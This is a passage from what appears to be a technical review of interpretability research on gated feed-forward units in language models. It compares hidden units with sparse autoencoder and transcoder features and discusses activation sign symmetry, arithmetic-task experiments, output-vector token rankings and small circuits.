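The units score about 0.07 lower than the autoencoders on description accuracy in both models. According to the paper, exactly two of the 14 texts are active, so labelling all of them inactive would score 0.86, higher than any method in the table. The difference from the random layer's score is therefore more informative than the raw score. In Gemma, the autoencoder scores 0.103 above the random layer and the units score 0.031 above it. In Llama, the autoencoder scores 0.161 above the random layer and the units 0.095.

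Keeping only a layer's ten largest activations nearly closes the gap with the autoencoders. These activations may be easy to describe, but they reproduce only 16% of the variance in the layer's output in Gemma and 24% in Llama.

Both the units and the random layer have almost no absorption, so the units' apparent advantage over autoencoders on this measure is weak evidence that the units represent clean concepts. The concept detection results are also weak evidence, because the random layer scores almost as high as the trained ones. Autoencoders do best on cue removal, where they score at least four times as high as the units, although the team found this measure unstable.

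Both kinds of feature failed at controlled edits. In one test, the edits were meant to change a single fact about an entity, such as Japan's capital, without changing others, such as its continent. They changed the intended fact in at most about 1% of cases. They left the other facts unchanged in over 90% of cases, but this is expected of edits that have so little effect.

The team concluded that units and autoencoder features are similarly interpretable, with autoencoder features slightly but consistently better on description accuracy and cue removal. The margins of error on description accuracy are about ±0.25, so the study can't show that the two are equal.

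For the human evaluation, one author examined 50 features of each kind from Gemma 2 2B without knowing where they came from, reading the ten texts with the highest activations for each feature. The evaluation included features from transcoders, which are wider, sparser layers trained to imitate a feed-forward layer. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024) introduced transcoders for language models.

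| Source | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Ten largest units | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Autoencoder | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

Only 28% of the units had a clear pattern, compared with 100% of the keys in Geva and colleagues' study. The older test was more lenient, requiring a pattern in only three of 25 passages, so the gate may not be the cause of the difference. Autoencoder features also did poorly on the stricter test, with clear patterns in 30%. With one annotator and 50 features of each kind, the two-point difference between units and autoencoder features is not meaningful.

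The evaluation probably underestimates what gated units respond to, because it counts a feature as active only when its activation is above zero. That works for autoencoder features, which are never negative. But a gated unit can also respond strongly with a negative activation, and the sign is partly a convention, so the annotator read only an arbitrary half of each unit's strong responses.

Activations of the ignored sign can also follow a pattern. Arora and colleagues examined some of the units that matter most for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. One unit in layer 30 activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on Russian nouns and pronouns. Another, in layer 19, activates negatively on plural subjects such as "they", while its positive activations follow a less clear pattern.

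Units and trained features can have similar scores without representing the same things. In the Gemma layer, only 527 of the 9,216 units had an output vector with a cosine above 0.9 to some transcoder feature, and 41% had no feature with a cosine above 0.3. Units with a close match were easier to read, with 23 out of 50 showing a clear pattern, compared with 9 out of 50 without a match. However, the search considered only vectors that point the same way, so it would have missed a unit whose output vector is the opposite of a feature's and whose activation is negative when the feature is active.

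Some gated units respond to readable patterns, but a full description of a unit must cover both its positive and negative activations. By the stricter test, most units have no clear pattern among their highest activations.

### How much is due to the gate?

Comparing released models can't show which findings hold in gated models, because the models also differ in size, training data and normalisation. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured how concentrated each unit's response is on a few tokens. A unit counted as selective if its response was more concentrated than those of 95% of random directions in the same layer, so 5% of units would pass by chance.

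In ten released gated models, 23% to 40% of units passed, compared with 22% in GPT-2 and 11% in OPT, which are ungated. This comparison doesn't establish that gating makes units more selective, because 38% of units passed in an ungated GELU model that Oskin trained. That model had GPT-2's depth and width but used different text, a longer context and no bias terms, so these differences can raise the share nearly to the top of the gated range without gating. Replacing GELU with ReLU in Oskin's model, with everything else fixed, raised the share to 64%.

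Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, made a more controlled comparison. They trained one-layer transformers to compute $(a+b) \bmod 113$, the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by 113. Nanda and colleagues (2023) had found that ungated models solve this problem with units whose activations each rise and fall at a particular frequency as the sum $s = a+b$ increases. Smithline and Mascioli measured the fraction of each unit's variation that was at its strongest frequency, which is 1 if the unit varies at only one frequency.

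The gated and ungated layers had nearly the same number of parameters, and both learned the task. The researchers also computed principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, to look for structure spread over many units.

| | Ungated layer | Gated layer |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 512 | 340 |
| Parameters | 131,712 | 130,560 |
| Average score of single units | 0.34 | 0.17 |
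| Score of the first principal component | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Average of the first six components | 0.36 | 0.46 |

Single units in the gated layer score about half as high as ungated ones, while the principal components score higher. Smithline and Mascioli conclude that gating preserves the structure but rotates it out of the individual units. Inspecting only single units would therefore miss much of how the gated model does arithmetic.

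Each average comes from five training runs, with standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.12, so the gap of 0.17 between them is only about twice its standard error. The mixture-of-experts versions provide stronger evidence, because their ungated units averaged 0.48 and their gated units 0.16, with less variation between runs.

In a further measurement from one training run, the ungated units scored 0.443. In the gated layer, the gate branch scored 0.360 and the linear branch 0.371, but their product scored only 0.220. The two projections therefore keep most of the structure, and most of the drop occurs when the layer multiplies them.

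Elementary trigonometry explains why multiplication would lower the score. If the gate follows one wave and the linear branch another, then

$$\cos(\omega_1 s)\cos(\omega_2 s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big((\omega_1+\omega_2)s\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big((\omega_1-\omega_2)s\big)$$

Each factor has a single frequency and would score 1. When the two factors have different frequencies, their product generally has two equally strong frequencies and scores 0.5. The product can therefore score low even when both rows are perfectly readable, so we should read the rows separately before deciding that a gated unit has no pattern.

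Smithline and Mascioli also applied the bilinear tensor method of Pearce and colleagues to the gated layer's weights, ignoring the activation function. The main patterns in the weights scored 0.38 on a similar measure, far higher than the single units did. The bilinear approximation evidently keeps much of the structure for this task, though it doesn't describe the layer exactly.

The experiment keeps the task, data and parameter count fixed, but it doesn't isolate the gate perfectly. Only the ungated layers had bias terms. The number of units also differed, though in a separate addition task, halving the width of an ungated layer barely changed its score. The main runs also lacked the normalisation that language models use, and Smithline and Mascioli report that adding it makes the differences between designs smaller. Gating can make single units harder to read, but we don't know how large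 the effect is in language models.

### Output vectors and related tokens

The claim about output vectors should transfer most easily, because the output matrix is linear in both designs. If we leave out the final normalisation and any effects through later layers, unit $i$ changes the score of token $t$ by

$$a_i\,(v_i \cdot e_t)$$

where $e_t$ is the token's output embedding. The gate affects only $a_i$. We can multiply $v_i$ by the output embeddings and rank the vocabulary exactly as in a ReLU model.

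The original evidence was strongest for a minority of units. Geva and colleagues took the 100 output vectors that gave the highest probability to their top token, nearly all from the upper layers. For 46 of them, that token followed at least one of the 50 passages that most strongly activated the corresponding key. One vector's top token was "each", which was the next word in 68% of its key's top passages.

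Gated models have similar units, such as the "well" and "there" units that Gerstner and Schütze describe in OLMo-7B. Avrahamy and colleagues also found groups of related tokens in the output vectors of Llama and Gemma.

The main change in gated models is that we have to read both ends of each unit's token ranking. A ReLU unit can only promote the tokens at the top, while a gated unit with a negative activation promotes those at the bottom. Oskin tested how much this matters by amplifying single components, including hidden units and the corresponding parts of attention layers, and checking whether the scores rose for the tokens read from their output vectors.

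| Model | Layer type | Share with negative activations | Correct, ignoring the sign | Correct, using the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ungated | 0% | 97% | 97% |
| Oskin's GELU model | Ungated | 4% | 92% | 96% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Gated | 48% | 52% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gated | 47% | 57% | 97% |

In the gated models, ignoring an activation's sign makes the prediction wrong almost half the time. The sign symmetry explains why negative activations are so common. If training is equally likely to produce either version of a unit, about half of the important activations should be negative, whatever the units represent.

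The high scores in the last column partly follow from algebra. Amplifying a component adds more of its output vector with the same sign, so its direct effect must raise the logits of the tokens that the vector promotes. The test mainly shows that later layers don't undo this effect. Few later layers could do so, because in both gated models at least 85% of the components that contribute most directly to a prediction are in the last quarter of the layers.

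Interpreting output vectors through the vocabulary works poorly in earlier layers, as it already did in Geva and colleagues' ReLU model. An output vector can also be ambiguous unless we know when the unit is active. In Oskin's GELU model, the vector alone narrowed what a component wrote to about a seventh of the vocabulary.

The claim therefore holds for many late units in gated models, if we account for the activation's sign. It doesn't describe every unit well in either gated or ungated models.

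### Recurring types of unit

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. Between 1% and 5% of units had counterparts in the other models that activated on the same inputs. Many of these units belonged to recognisable families, including prediction units, which make a set of related tokens more likely, and suppression units, which make such a set less likely.

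The prediction and suppression families don't transfer directly to gated layers. Negating both a gated unit's input row and its output vector would turn an apparent prediction unit into a suppression unit without changing the model. The same unit can also promote a set of tokens in one text and suppress it in another. "Prediction" and "suppression" therefore better describe a gated unit's effect on a particular input than the unit itself.

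Gerstner and Schütze's six classes avoid this problem because the sign symmetry doesn't affect them. The classes recur across 12 gated models, though the share of units in each class varies. This is good evidence that certain relations between a unit's input and output recur, but it doesn't show that the same concepts recur.

Arora and colleagues provide evidence about concepts. They found 257 units with a large effect on the answer to the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They chose 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had found the same categories in a different model, using trained features instead of units.

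Arora and colleagues then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This could change the model's top answer for every group except "state", five of the six. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as the group's description suggests. The units therefore affect the answer in the expected way, but the team selected them by hand from a much larger set, with the earlier categories available as a guide. We can't tell from this how many of the other 234 units fit a recognisable type.

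So types of unit recur in gated models, but we have no count of the individual units that recur between training runs, like the one we have for GPT-2. The method used for GPT-2 would have to be changed to accept correlations near −1 as well as 1, because a unit's counterpart in another run might have the opposite activation on every token.

### Small sets of units

The older evidence gave little support for small sets of units. In Geva and colleagues' ReLU model, the token favoured by a layer's output did not match the top token of any single unit's output vector in at least 68% of cases, so the layer's result usually came from a combination of units. In 2024, *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* still warned that tracing a behaviour through individual units could give intractably large circuits.

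Arora and colleagues found much smaller circuits in gated models, such as the roughly 200 units behind subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They scored a set of units $C$ by how much it preserves of $m$, the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

They computed $m(C)$ with the units outside the set fixed at their average activations, and $m(\varnothing)$ with all units fixed this way. A perfect set scores 1. They also did the reverse, fixing the units in the set at their averages and leaving the rest unchanged. If the set is good, this should remove all of the preference, which shows that the other units can't produce it by themselves.

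The 200 units came close to a perfect score on both measures. That figure counts one unit at two token positions as two, so it covers at most 200 of the model's 458,752 units. Sparse autoencoders needed about as many features, but the hidden units matched them only once the team had a better way of estimating each unit's effect.

Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which use GEGLU. As in Llama, the circuits were roughly 100 times smaller with hidden units than with layer outputs, and competitive with autoencoders. The result therefore holds in two model families and with both SiLU and GELU gates, but it comes from a narrow task with short sentences built from four templates. Even in this setting, 200 units are a lot for a person to examine, and they acknowledge that comprehensive circuits are still too large to interpret easily.

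Oskin reports much smaller numbers, partly because the counting method differs. Contributions to a token's score can be positive or negative, and most of them cancel. Suppose two units contribute 6 and 4, and 200 others contribute 1 or −1 in equal numbers. The net contribution is 10, so the two large units are enough to reach 90% of it. If we ignore signs, the total is 210, and we need 181 units to reach 90%. For Llama 3.2 1B, the signed count gives 101 components and the unsigned count 63,285.

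Oskin then searched for the smallest set of components that could produce a prediction without the rest. The test was to zero all other components at the current token position and check whether the model still chose the same next token.

| Model | Layer type | Components for 90% of the net | Smallest sufficient set | Successful searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | Ungated | 81 | 6 | 131 of 150 |
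| OPT 125M | Ungated | 31 | 16 | 141 of 150 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gated | 208 | 2 | 134 of 150 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Gated | 101 | 6 | 60 of 150 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Gated | 162 | 4 | 102 of 150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Gated | 191 | 2 | 32 of 60 |
| Mistral 7B | Gated | 330 | 2 | 47 of 60 |

Random sets of the same size never produced the prediction. The same number of components with the largest contributions produced it in at most 22% of cases, so the search finds combinations that ranking by contribution misses.

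However, two components don't account for a whole behaviour in the way Arora and colleagues' 200 units do. Oskin's test leaves every earlier token position intact, so attention can still read everything computed there. It also removes everything that pushed towards other tokens, which makes it easier for the original token to remain the top prediction. Each set is also specific to one prediction. Depending on the model, 79% to 100% of the components appeared in only one set, whereas Arora and colleagues' circuit works on new sentences of the same kind.

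In the table, gated models also seem to need smaller sets, but the ungated models are the smallest and oldest in the group. The searches also failed more often in several gated models. Llama 3.2 1B has results for only 40% of its predictions, compared with 87% for GPT-2. If the missing predictions depend on larger sets, leaving them out makes the gated models look more concentrated than they are.

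Small sets of hidden units can therefore carry a narrow behaviour in gated models, and the evidence for this is stronger than for the older designs. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may let a layer hold more features without losing sparsity, but they tested no ungated model. To find out whether the gate helps, we would need to run their method on two models that differ only in their feed-forward layers.
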